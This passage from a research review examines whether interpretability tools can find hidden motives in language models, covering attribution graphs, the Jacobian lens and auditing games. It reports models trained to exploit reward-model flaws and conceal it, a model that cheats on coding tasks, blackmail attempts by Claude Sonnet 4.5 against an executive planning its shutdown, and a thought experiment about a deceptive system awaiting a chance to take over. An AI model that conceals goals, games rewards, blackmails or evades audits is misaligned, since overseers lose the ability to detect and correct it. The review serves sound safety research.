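where $m$ is the logit difference, $N$ is the full model and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything ablated. A circuit that recovers nothing scores 0 and one that matches the model scores 1, but the ratio can go outside this range. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports 3.48 for one circuit in a small model and 0.07 for another in a larger one.

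Since any circuit becomes faithful if it is large enough, Mueller and colleagues measure $f$ at ten sizes, from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. If $C_k$ is the circuit that contains a share $k$ of the connections, their two scores are

$$\mathrm{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk, \qquad \mathrm{CMD} = \int_0^1 |1-f(C_k)|\,dk$$

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is higher when a method finds parts that help with the task. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between the circuit's performance and the full model's, so 0 is best. A circuit that outperforms the full model raises the CPR but worsens the CMD, because it must have left out parts that hold the model back. Researchers who want to know what a model does, including what it does badly, need the CMD.

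The best method overall estimates the effect of each connection from gradients, which takes much less compute than ablating connections one by one. The table compares its CMD scores for Llama 3.1 8B on the benchmark's tasks with those of a method that selects whole components and those of a random selection of connections.

| Method | Indirect object | Arithmetic | Simple multiple choice | Science questions, easy | Science questions, hard |
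|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connections, chosen by gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Whole components, chosen by gradients | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Random connections | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

The best method does far better than chance, which is progress, but it does worse on the science questions, the most realistic of the tasks. These scores are about where the computation happens, and a separate part of the benchmark covers what is being computed. In that part, researchers propose a variable that the model might use, such as the carried one in addition, and try to find the features that hold it. To test this on 17 + 25, researchers replace the features' values with those from 30 + 47, which has no carry. If the features hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42.

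No method did well on this test. In Llama 3.1 8B, the output matched the prediction at most 66% of the time at the best layer, and the results for Gemma 2 2B were at chance. Yet the table shows a near-perfect circuit for Llama's arithmetic. Researchers can evidently locate the connections a behaviour depends on without knowing the algorithm. Locating a circuit for a harmful behaviour would not automatically tell them what the model was trying to achieve.

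In this part of the benchmark, sparse autoencoder features were no better than ordinary neurons for locating variables, and a method that learns its directions from labelled examples did best overall. Anyone who used that method to look for a motive would first need a hypothesis about the motive.

### Anthropic's attribution graphs

Anthropic's researchers have tried to trace circuits without choosing the variables in advance. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, start by building a replacement model, a copy of a language model in which sparse features do the work of the MLPs. They train a cross-layer transcoder, whose features read from one layer and can contribute to that layer and all later ones. The transcoder approximates the MLP output at layer $\ell$ as

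$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}\,a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ lists the strengths of the features that read from layer $\ell'$ and $W_{dec}^{\ell'\to\ell}$ holds the directions they write at layer $\ell$. The replacement model keeps the original attention heads.

The most direct test is whether the replacement model predicts the same next token as the original model. Ameisen and colleagues found that, for an 18-layer research model, a replacement with 10 million features did so on 50% of randomly sampled prompts. They counted only cases where the original model was right but less than 80% confident, which excluded the easiest tokens. The 50% figure applies only to this small model. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, they trained a transcoder with 30 million features. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model.

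To study a single prompt, researchers add the missing part of each reconstruction back in as an error node and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The corrected model's output then matches the original model's exactly, but only because the error nodes supply what the features miss. An attribution graph shows how strongly the tokens, features and error nodes influence one another and the output. Researchers can interpret a feature by looking at text that activates it, but error nodes have no interpretation, and the graph doesn't show where they came from.

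Two scores measure how much a graph relies on error nodes. Both first scale the influences on each node to add up to 1. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that traces back to the prompt's tokens through features alone. The completeness score is the average share of a node's input that doesn't come from errors, with more weight on nodes that matter more to the output. It is unrelated to Wang and colleagues' test of the same name.

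Suppose the output depends on a chain of two features that starts from a token, and that the output and both features each receive 10% of their input from errors. Then

$$\text{completeness} = 0.9, \qquad \text{replacement} = 0.9^3 \approx 0.73$$

The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because an unexplained step anywhere in a chain interrupts the explanation. In one of Ameisen and colleagues' example graphs, completeness was 0.80 and replacement was 0.61. When they used a separate transcoder for each layer instead of a cross-layer transcoder, completeness hardly changed, at 0.78, but replacement fell to 0.37. Cross-layer features shorten the chains. On another prompt, the average chain had 2.3 steps with cross-layer features and 3.7 without them.

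Even so, a full graph can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it before reading it. For one prompt about an acronym, a graph with 236 nodes had a completeness of 0.87, and the default pruning left 55 nodes and a completeness of 0.70. The simplified diagrams in the papers show even less. Ameisen and colleagues chose not to score these diagrams because the diagrams often leave out necessary but uninteresting steps.

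### Whether the graph matches the model

A replacement model could give the right answers through a different mechanism from the original model's, so Ameisen and colleagues also tested whether changing a feature has the effect that the graph predicts, which they call mechanistic faithfulness. The predicted influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablation. They also made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and the original, and compared the effects one layer later. The effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4, and the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better, but the discrepancies grew slightly more with them, so better reconstruction does not guarantee a more accurate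 account of the mechanism.

The graphs can still reveal algorithms that nobody specified in advance. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one path estimates the sum while another works out its last digit, and the two combine to give 95. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98, changing only the last digit. If Llama adds in a similar way, that could explain why Mueller and colleagues had trouble finding a carried 1, but nobody has shown that the two models use the same method.

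Ameisen and colleagues also describe cases where the graphs are of little use. Because the method takes attention patterns as given, it cannot explain why the model attended to one token rather than another. For example, Claude answers "B" to a multiple-choice question about when the Second World War ended. The graph traces this answer to the "B" beside 1945 but doesn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. By default, the graphs also show only active features, so they can miss the cause of behaviour that depends on a feature being suppressed. In another case, the team scrambled the spelling of a request for malware, and Claude refused it. Almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the team couldn't trace where the refusal came from. A safety team would most want explanations for strange inputs like this, but they are unlike the text on which researchers train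 transcoders.

### Planning a rhyme and pursuing a hidden goal

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to a range of behaviours in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The closest thing to a goal in the model's ordinary behaviour is a planned rhyme. Given a line of verse that ended in "grab it", Claude wrote a second line that ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and another candidate, "habit", were already active at the line break, before the second line began. The researchers had expected the model to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when the researchers did it at the line break.

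This is good evidence that a model can represent an outcome in advance and work toward it. But this plan covers only one line of a poem, whereas a motive would influence the model across many situations. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. They could not tell whether the model had made no plan in the others or their transcoder had missed the features. A researcher who looked for a dangerous plan and found none would face the same uncertainty.

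They also studied a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained, like the model in an earlier auditing exercise, to have a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scores a model's answers during training. The model did not disclose this goal when asked, but the graphs contained features for the flaws, and these were tied to the model's representation of the assistant character it plays. This is much closer to a circuit for a motive than the rhyme example is, since the goal affects many kinds of answer. But the researchers already knew the goal, so the result does not show that they would have recognised such a circuit in a model whose goal was unknown.

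### Hand-picked behaviours

Researchers chose nearly all the behaviours in these studies themselves. Wang and colleagues picked indirect object identification partly because the task "admits an interpretable algorithm". Lindsey and colleagues say their cases are undoubtedly a biased sample, shaped by what their tools can show. They estimate that attribution graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts we've tried", and even the successes captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Critics object that success on such cases is weak evidence of how well researchers could explain a behaviour they had not chosen. A model's motives might be harder to explain than the behaviours chosen so far.

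Even on the behaviours researchers choose to study, a model that ran only on what they can explain would often perform worse than a far smaller model. One participant in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* points out that GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's performance when measured from a baseline of mean ablation. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score high on loss explained without covering anything that GPT-2 small can't do.

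In *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026) looked for the part of a given size that best reproduces the full model's output. A small part, mostly from the early layers, was enough to reconstruct the most probable next tokens. This fits Bushnaq's conjecture that a large model could lose most of its circuits and still get common tokens roughly right. Researchers who score a circuit only by the top prediction may therefore overlook most of the computation.

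Another participant in the dialogue replied that some of the lost performance may come from the ablation itself rather than from flaws in the explanation, because any ablation puts the model into an unusual state. They also thought that an incomplete explanation could still be useful, and that circuits such as induction heads at least show that models are not an incomprehensible mess. These points support continuing the research, but they don't establish how often it would succeed on a behaviour that nobody had selected.

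Researchers could answer that part of the objection by drawing behaviours or parts of a model at random, trying to explain each one, and reporting the failures along with the successes. Some of this work exists. Ameisen and colleagues' 50% comes from randomly sampled prompts, and they report average replacement and completeness scores for a set of ordinary text. Mueller and colleagues included two tasks because earlier work had largely or entirely neglected them. But these scores come from automatic procedures that don't require anyone to understand the result. Lindsey and colleagues' estimate of a quarter does concern human understanding, but it is informal, and they don't present the prompts they tried as a random sample.

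Even a perfect result on random prompts could miss a rare motive. If researchers drew 300 random prompts and explained the model's behaviour on all of them, they could be 95% confident that their explanations would fail on fewer than 1% of similar prompts, because $0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$. But a motive that affects one prompt in 100,000 would have only about a 0.3% chance of appearing in the sample.

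Sampling parts of the model instead of prompts would avoid this problem, since the weights behind a motive can be inspected even when it is dormant. Ameisen and colleagues tried to read the connections between features directly from the weights, without prompts. This worked well for addition, where they could restrict the search to a few thousand relevant features. In general, they found the connections hard to understand, partly because many of the strongest ones link features that are never active together and so don't affect what the model does. They could filter these out using records of which features occur together on ordinary text, but such a filter could also remove the connections of a motive that ordinary text never activates.

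## Whether a high explained share includes the part that matters for goals

Even an explanation that scores 100% can leave out a model's motive. In *vojtakovarik s shortform*, a page of short forum posts, Vojta Kovařík imagines a superintelligent system X that pretends to be a helpful assistant A and does exactly what A would do, except in situations where it could take over the world. The explanation "X is behaving as A" correctly predicts X's output on every input that researchers test, so it explains all of the measured loss, but X would still kill the people who deployed it.

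Kovařík allows one exception, which is that developers who deployed the explanation in place of the system would be running A, which is harmless. Today's explanations are far from good enough to use this way, since replacing even a single layer with its reconstruction seriously damaged GPT-4's predictions.

### One input in a million

The argument works for much less dramatic cases too. Suppose a motive changes a model's behaviour on one input in a million, and an explanation leaves the motive out but is right about everything else. On the affected inputs, its predictions are bad enough to add 10 nats to the loss. Suppose also that deleting the activations altogether would add 10 nats on every input. The score is then

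$$1-\frac{10^{-6}\times 10}{10} = 99.9999\%$$

Real scores leave much more unexplained. Gao and colleagues reported 98.2% for GPT-4, and the remaining 1.8% is 18,000 times as much as this motive would add, so nobody could pick out the motive's contribution from the rest.

A random sample of inputs would also probably miss the motive, as in the earlier calculation for random prompts. If the motive responds only to an opportunity that never occurs in the test text, it won't affect the average, no matter how large the sample is.

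Rare inputs matter a lot for safety. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* argues that much of a model's complexity exists to handle cases that no simple rule covers, and that risks often arise in those cases.

A shallow explanation can also score well. *Dmitry's Koan* describes an "interpretation" of a large Llama model that consists only of statistics about which sequences of three or four tokens are common. These statistics fit on a personal computer, yet they explain almost all of the Llama model's improvement in loss over a network with random weights. They would explain about as much whether or not the model had a hidden motive.

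### The replies to Kovařík

Kovařík first wrote that the percentage of loss explained isn't a good metric. After commenters objected, he revised the claim to say that the metric isn't enough to get guarantees, and agreed that it is a good way to track intellectual progress in the field.

One reply is that researchers use the percentage to check an explanation of the model's internals, and nobody expects the percentage itself to give the warning. On this view, "X is behaving as A" describes only outputs, whereas a proper explanation of X would list its working parts, including whatever part checks whether a takeover is possible. In mechanistic anomaly detection, by contrast, researchers flag any behaviour that their existing explanations fail to cover, without trying to understand the internals.

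Another reply is that explaining a high share of loss in terms a person can follow would itself be impressive. The commenter makes an exception for tasks such as arithmetic, where people already know a good algorithm and could wrongly assume the model uses it. For those tasks, researchers need to check the model's internals with a method such as causal scrubbing. The statistics in *Dmitry's Koan* may be another exception, since they are also easy to follow. The reply is more convincing if researchers measure the score from a baseline that already includes such statistics.

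The most substantial reply is that an explanation that covers 99.9% of the loss and that researchers have validated on the model's internals would probably include almost everything interesting that training put into the model. In typical stories about deceptive models, the model reasons about its situation on a fairly large fraction of inputs, so an explanation this complete would probably have to describe that reasoning. The same thread includes the concession that the missing 0.1% could be the part that kills everyone. A motive might also have entered the model outside ordinary training, for example through a backdoor that somebody inserted.

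### How often a motive runs

The disagreement therefore depends largely on how often a model runs its goal-relevant computation. Let $p$ be the share of inputs on which this computation affects the output, and $d$ the loss that an explanation adds on those inputs by leaving it out. Let $R$ be the difference between the baseline loss and the model's own loss. An explanation that is otherwise perfect can omit the computation and still achieve a score of $s$ if

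$$p\,d \le (1-s)\,R$$

With $s = 99.9\%$ and $R = 10$ nats, the right-hand side is 0.01 nats. A motive that affects one input in ten and adds 0.5 nats each time contributes 0.05 nats on average, so the explanation has to include it. The one-in-a-million motive contributes only 0.00001 nats, so the explanation could omit a thousand such motives.

But a computation can run often and rarely change the output. On every input, a deceptive model might work out that somebody could be watching and then answer just as an honest assistant would. An explanation that replaced this reasoning with "answer helpfully" would still match the model's outputs on those inputs, so the 99.9% argument needs the validation on internals. If the model produces good answers by reasoning about what its trainers want, a correct account of how it produces them has to include that reasoning.

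Validation would help much less with a motive that waits for an opportunity. Suppose a small circuit checks every input for a chance to take over and outputs "no" on the whole test set. To test the claim that this circuit doesn't matter, causal scrubbing replaces its activation with the one from another test input. That activation also means "no", so the model's output stays the same and the false claim passes. A researcher who read the circuit might still work out its purpose, but the score would give them no reason to examine it.

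Some researchers want to replace the percentage with a proof. In AXRP's *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability* (2025), a podcast interview, the host Daniel Filan describes a benchmark in which researchers turn their explanation of a network into a proof about it, then score how good the proven bound is and how short the proof is. Length matters because anyone with enough time could prove a bound by checking every input, whereas a short proof requires some insight into how the network works.

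A proof covers every input in its scope, including untested ones. But a bound on average performance would still allow one failure in a million, and the method may not extend to large models. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that supported the work, considers provable guarantees for large networks unworkable as a long-term goal. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's alternative, which is to look for mathematical explanations that could still verify that a network won't behave dangerously in unforeseen situations.

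### The Jacobian lens

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, studies which internal representations a model is poised to put into words. It also provides some evidence about how often motives are active. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain broadcasts it to many specialised processes at once. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), cautions that the results don't settle whether Claude is conscious.

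The method starts with an activation $h_{\ell,t}$ at layer $\ell$ and token $t$. A small change to it alters the final-layer activation at that token and at every later token $t'$. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that gives the sizes of these effects. The researchers calculated it on a thousand passages like those in the model's training text and averaged the results:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t'\ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

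They then used the average to turn an activation into a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

Here $W_U$ is the table the model uses to turn its final activation into token scores, norm is a standard rescaling, and softmax converts the scores to probabilities. The words at the top of the list are those the activation would make the model more likely to produce, now or later, in an average context. Averaging is essential because an activation may raise a word's probability on a single prompt for reasons specific to that prompt.

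For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" with "8". Neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word "spider", but it appears in the lens in the middle layers. To test whether the model uses this representation, the researchers swapped it for another. Each token has its own direction, called a J-lens vector. If $V$ holds the vectors for "spider" and "ant", the swap is

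$$c = V^{\dagger}h, \qquad h_{\text{patched}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c)-c\big)$$

where $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ gives the amounts of the two vectors in the activation and $\sigma$ exchanges them. Everything else in the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model answered "6". On 50 questions of this kind, the swap made the predicted answer the most probable one 70% of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

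### A tenth of the variance

The vocabulary contains more tokens than an activation has dimensions, so a large enough mixture of J-lens vectors could probably rebuild any activation. The researchers therefore defined the J-space as the set of activations that can be built by adding together a few J-lens vectors in positive amounts. To estimate how many vectors are in use at once, they added them to a reconstruction until the next one helped less than a random direction would. The typical number was about 25 in the middle layers. These vectors explained at most 10% of the activations' variance beyond what an equal number of random directions explained. *J-Space* (2026), an independent explainer, notes that this does not mean the J-space takes up 10% of the model's dimensions or holds 10% of its information.

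The small J-space part of a concept's representation has a disproportionate effect on what the model reports and how it reasons. The researchers split the model's overall representation of a concept into a J-space part, with 6–7% of the variance in the median case, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and then name it. When they swapped in the J-space part of another item's representation, that item became one of the model's five most probable answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped in the remainder. They scaled both changes to the same size, so the difference came from their direction.

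They found a similar pattern on 90 questions with an unspoken intermediate step, like the one about the spider. The J-space part of the intermediate concept usually accounted for 10–15% of its variance. Swapping that part changed the answer as predicted 61% of the time, while swapping the remainder did so 28% of the time. The 28% fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space part at its original value, so most of the remainder's effect came from later layers writing the new concept into the J-space.

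The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens vectors at every token across a range of layers, except any that stood for words the model was about to output. The heaviest version reduced accuracy on multi-step questions to near zero. But the model could still classify the sentiment of a text, answer multiple-choice questions and find answers in a passage almost as well as before. Its summaries, translations and sonnets became much worse than those of an intact Haiku 4.5. Its performance on mathematical word problems fell less when it wrote out its working, presumably because it no longer had to keep the intermediate results in the J-space.

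Ablating the J-space disturbed most next-token predictions on ordinary text far less than it disturbed multi-step reasoning. An explanation that left out the J-space could therefore reach roughly 90% explained variance and predict most tokens correctly, while describing a model that can hardly reason in two steps. The J-space is in use at most tokens, so the explanation would score well because variance is a poor guide to importance, not because the J-space is rarely used. An explanation that covered 99.9% of the loss would probably have to include the J-space, since ablating it did spoil some ordinary predictions, such as those that depended on the topic of a clinical paper.

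The result also undermines the earlier Bayes' rule calculation's assumption that a motive is equally likely to be anywhere in the model. Under that assumption, inspecting a tenth of the model and finding nothing would lower a 10% chance of a dangerous motive only to 9.1%. If any such motive had an 80% chance of appearing in that tenth, the same search would lower it to 2.2%. Nobody knows the right figure for the J-space, but searching the right tenth could lower the probability much more than searching the other nine tenths.

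### Looking for planted motives with the lens

The researchers tried the lens on another model with a hidden goal of exploiting biases in the reward model, which scores its answers during training. They checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 words in the lens as the model began its response. Both words appeared consistently, even on prompts unrelated to the biases, such as "What is 17 times 23?". Neither appeared on any prompt in a comparison model without the planted goal. Neither word appeared with the logit lens, an older method that applies $W_U$ without $J_\ell$, in the model that had the goal.

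This supports the replies to Kovařík, because the model represented something related to its hidden objective even when doing arithmetic. However, leaving that representation out would barely change the explained variance. If 25 vectors account for at most 10% of the variance, they average at most 0.4% each. Losing the parts of the activation along "reward" and "bias" would then lower the explained share by less than one percentage point, although those parts are present on prompts of every kind.

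The researchers got a different result from a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. On ordinary coding requests, including one for a function to validate credit card numbers, its lens readouts at the start of the response contained words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud". They found no such signal on prompts unrelated to coding, so a developer who inspected this model only during everyday conversation would have had no warning. How often a motive is active may therefore vary a lot between models, and two models with artificially planted motives can't show which pattern is more common.

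These words also don't amount to a motive. In the coding model, the words appeared after the model had trained on documents about cheating but before the reinforcement learning that taught it to cheat, so they may partly reflect what it had read. The researchers also knew what to look for. In the other model, "reward" and "bias" appeared among words such as "ai", "chat" and "bot", and an auditor who didn't already know the objective might have overlooked them.

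In a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, "leverage" in the lens output did not by itself mean that the model would attempt blackmail. The model acted as an email assistant and learned that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. Before the model replied, the lens output included "leverage", "threat" and "survival", but the model attempted blackmail in none of 180 trials. The output also included "fake" and "fictional", signs that the model recognised a test. When the researchers removed the vectors for 28 words and word fragments related to testing, the model attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials.

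### Motives the lens could miss

Some of Claude's processing bypasses the J-space even when it uses the same information. Researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. When they asked for a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when they asked it to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. In another test, Claude broke lines of text at about the right length, although a character count appeared in the lens only when a question required it.

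The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might also bypass the J-space. This complicates the argument that frequent motives are easier to find. If training reinforced a motive on a large share of inputs, the model might pursue it as automatically as it continues a Spanish sentence. An explanation would still have to cover this computation to get a high enough score, but someone reading the lens might see no sign of the motive.

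The lens is also incomplete for concepts the model could put into words. It has directions only for single tokens, and no single token expresses a motive such as behaving well until oversight ends. The J-space paper does include extensions for longer phrases. The lens's readouts are mostly noise in about the first third of the layers. At the start of the middle layers, the next layer amplified some sparse autoencoder features more strongly than it amplified J-lens vectors. The researchers took this as further evidence that the lens only partly captures the representations they were looking for.

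A model can also influence what appears in the J-space, though not very precisely. When the researchers told a model to ignore a concept while it copied out an unrelated sentence, the concept appeared less often than when they told it to think about the concept, but more often than when they didn't mention it. Training can change the contents too. After the researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give an ethical reflection whenever someone interrupted it to ask for one, words such as "ethical" and "honest" appeared in the J-space even without an interruption, and the model behaved better. Removing those representations largely reversed the improvement. Here the words and the behaviour changed together, but a training method that changed only the words would make the lens misleading.

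Anthropic's own researchers ran all the main experiments on Claude models. The company has released code for the core methods and an online demonstration on open models. It also invited outside experts to comment. According to *J-Space*, the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache consider the results strong evidence that a model can make information available for flexible use, as a global workspace would. Their commentary addresses the comparison with human consciousness, not whether the lens could find an unknown motive.

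The explainer also includes a reproduction on Gemma 3 4B, with a prompt about the animal that spins webs. The Jacobian lens ranked "spiders" first in layers 22–24 of 34, while the logit lens showed "spider" only after layer 26. This supports the claim that the Jacobian lens can find an unspoken concept earlier than the logit lens, including in another developer's model. But the reproduction uses a single prompt, and the explainer doesn't report repeating the swaps or ablations on Gemma. Those experiments are the main evidence that such a small share of the variance matters so much.

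## Tests on models with planted motives

Researchers can't check whether a tool reveals an ordinary model's motives, because nobody knows what those motives are. Instead, they train a hidden objective into a model and ask auditors who don't know the objective to find it. They call this an auditing game and score it by the share of attempts that succeed.

That score is closer to what a developer needs than explained variance or faithfulness. In the earlier Bayes' rule calculation, $c$ stood for the share of the model's computation that inspectors had examined. It should instead be the probability that the inspectors would have found the motive if it existed, which an auditing game estimates directly, at least for planted motives.

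### A model that exploits its scorer

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic proposed auditing games in their 2025 paper *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had learned to exploit errors in the reward models that score answers during training. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how a variant of Claude 3.5 Haiku acquired this goal. It first trained on text that included documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share, such as a liking for recipes with chocolate and a dislike of advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal doing so.

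Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted an audit as a win only if the auditor established that the model knows its odd habits exploit documented flaws in reward models. Noticing a habit, such as putting chocolate in every recipe, was not enough. The game therefore tests whether auditors can identify the motive behind a behaviour as well as the behaviour.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four human teams that looked for the objective found it. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, success in earlier work on this game relied crucially on access to the model's training data. A sparse autoencoder can help an auditor search that data, and *The Geometry of Concepts* mentions a quick success achieved this way.

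### Agents in place of human auditors

Expert human auditors are scarce, and each can play a game only once because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore gave the same game to an AI agent, a language model that plans and carries out an investigation by itself. The agent could chat with the target, analyse its training data and use interpretability tools. It found the hidden goal in 13% of attempts. It tended to stick to its early hypotheses, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the rate to 42%.

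With these rates as $c$, an audit that found nothing would lower the estimated chance of a dangerous motive from 10% to 8.8% for a single agent and 6.1% for the combined agents. These reductions may be too large, because Bricken and colleagues developed the agents on the same game they used for the test. The calculation also assumes that auditors never report a motive that isn't there.

Bricken and colleagues found that interpretability tools and semantic search, which retrieves training documents by meaning, were key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the agents failed with a sparse autoencoder whose training text left out the documents about the Oxford paper, though they could succeed with one trained on the same data as the target. They worry that the successful autoencoder served mainly as a complicated search engine for incriminating documents, and that sparse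 autoencoders miss concepts that are rare in their training text or that a model has pieced together from many documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give no reconstruction score for either dictionary, and the two scores need not have differed much. Suppose the failed dictionary lacked one feature, for the idea of a reward-model bias. Suppose also that this feature would be active once at the start of every 200-token reply and account for 5% of the variance there. Its absence would lower explained variance by

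$$\frac{1}{200}\times 5\% = 0.025\%$$

A difference of 0.025 percentage points would be easy to miss, even though the audit's result depends on it. The difference would be larger on the documents about the Oxford paper, but a developer who doesn't yet know the motive has no such documents to test on.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the game with a dictionary trained only on general text. They used a newer agent and a revised grading rule, so their results aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones. The dictionary did not reliably raise the agent's success rate, whatever other tools the agent had. It had features for single habits, such as putting chocolate in recipes, but none for the reward-model bias that linked them. A natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into text and rebuilds the activation from that text, did help agents that had no access to the training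 data.

Agents that could search only the text from the first stage of training, which contained the invented documents, did better than agents that could also search the later data. Agents with the later data mostly searched there, apparently because they assumed that bad behaviour came from later training. Agents with only the earlier text often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. A developer auditing an ordinary model can't count on finding a document that describes its motive.

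### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

A test on one model with one goal can't show which tools work in general. For AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 test models from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, some of which are closer to habits than to motives. The behaviours include constant flattery, a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and writing code that only appears to solve an impossible problem.

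The researchers trained 56 models, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. To plant a behaviour, they used either 3,000 conversations in which an assistant showed it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or 40,000 invented documents about evaluations in which a fictitious assistant had shown it. They then trained the model not to confess. The milder method gave the model discreet answers to imitate, and the stricter one also penalised confessions.

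The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, and in most conditions it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it submitted ten guesses. An attempt succeeded if any guess matched the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the auditor 16 times on each target with each tool. The table gives overall success rates for the conditions with the largest and smallest effects.

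| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Continuing raw text, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Generating the user's messages, with a helper model | 53.2% |
| Forcing the first words of a reply, with a helper model | 51.6% |
| None, ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| The same three techniques without a helper model | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
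| Pushing activations toward honesty | 22.3% |

None of the three best tools uses the model's activations. Internal tools helped mainly on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and received the milder concealment training. On those models, agents succeeded 46.9% of the time on average with five internal tools and 40.2% with chat alone. On models trained on conversations with the milder concealment, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. After the stricter concealment training, agents with internal tools did worse than agents with chat alone, by 3.5 percentage points on the document-trained models and 3.8 on the conversation-trained ones.

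The best internal tools were activation oracles, models trained to answer questions about activations, and steering derived from prompts that elicit confessions. Sparse autoencoders gave little overall benefit on any type of target, but they made a large difference in one case. Some models had a hidden scepticism about AI regulation that they expressed only when discussing specific laws. On the easiest version of this target to audit, the agent succeeded in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about AI policy until the bias showed. The agent succeeded in 14 of 16 attempts with activation oracles and 15 of 16 with two of the helper-assisted techniques.

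Sheshadri and colleagues used the same published set of Llama autoencoders throughout. A score computed once on the original model would therefore have been the same for every target model, so a developer could not have used it to predict which behaviours the autoencoders would help to find.

Three of the five internal tools, including the autoencoders and the activation oracles, read activations only on 50 general investigation prompts, which limits what they could find. One planted behaviour was to give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers and normal feedback to everyone else. No internal tool helped the agent find it. The autoencoders and activation oracles may have failed because none of the 50 prompts triggered the behaviour. When the agent had the target model generate the user's side of a conversation, the model often produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The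 agent then tested how the model treated people from different laboratories. With this tool, it succeeded in 15 of 16 attempts on one of the two versions with milder concealment and 14 of 16 on the other.

If the best tool's 58% were the chance of finding a dangerous motive, an audit that found none would lower a 10% chance that the model has one to 4.5%. The average across tools was 22.2% on the hardest targets, which were trained on conversations and given the stricter concealment training. At that rate, the chance would fall only to 8.0%. Both rates overstate $c$, because the agent always submits ten guesses. It would also submit ten for a model with nothing to hide, so a developer would have to work out which guess, if any, was right.

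### Evidence found and evidence used

A tool can produce the right evidence without improving the audit. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three problems.

Agents often fail to use a good tool, or use it badly. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text continuation, the agent never tried it. When agents could choose the first words of the target's reply, they often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. The helper model fixed this by generating many varied inputs automatically, which explains most of its advantage.

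Noisy tools also distract agents from methods that work. Models steered toward honesty often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents pursued those false leads. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They identified a hidden concern for animal welfare in 37 of 64 attempts, while agents with chat alone did so in 60.

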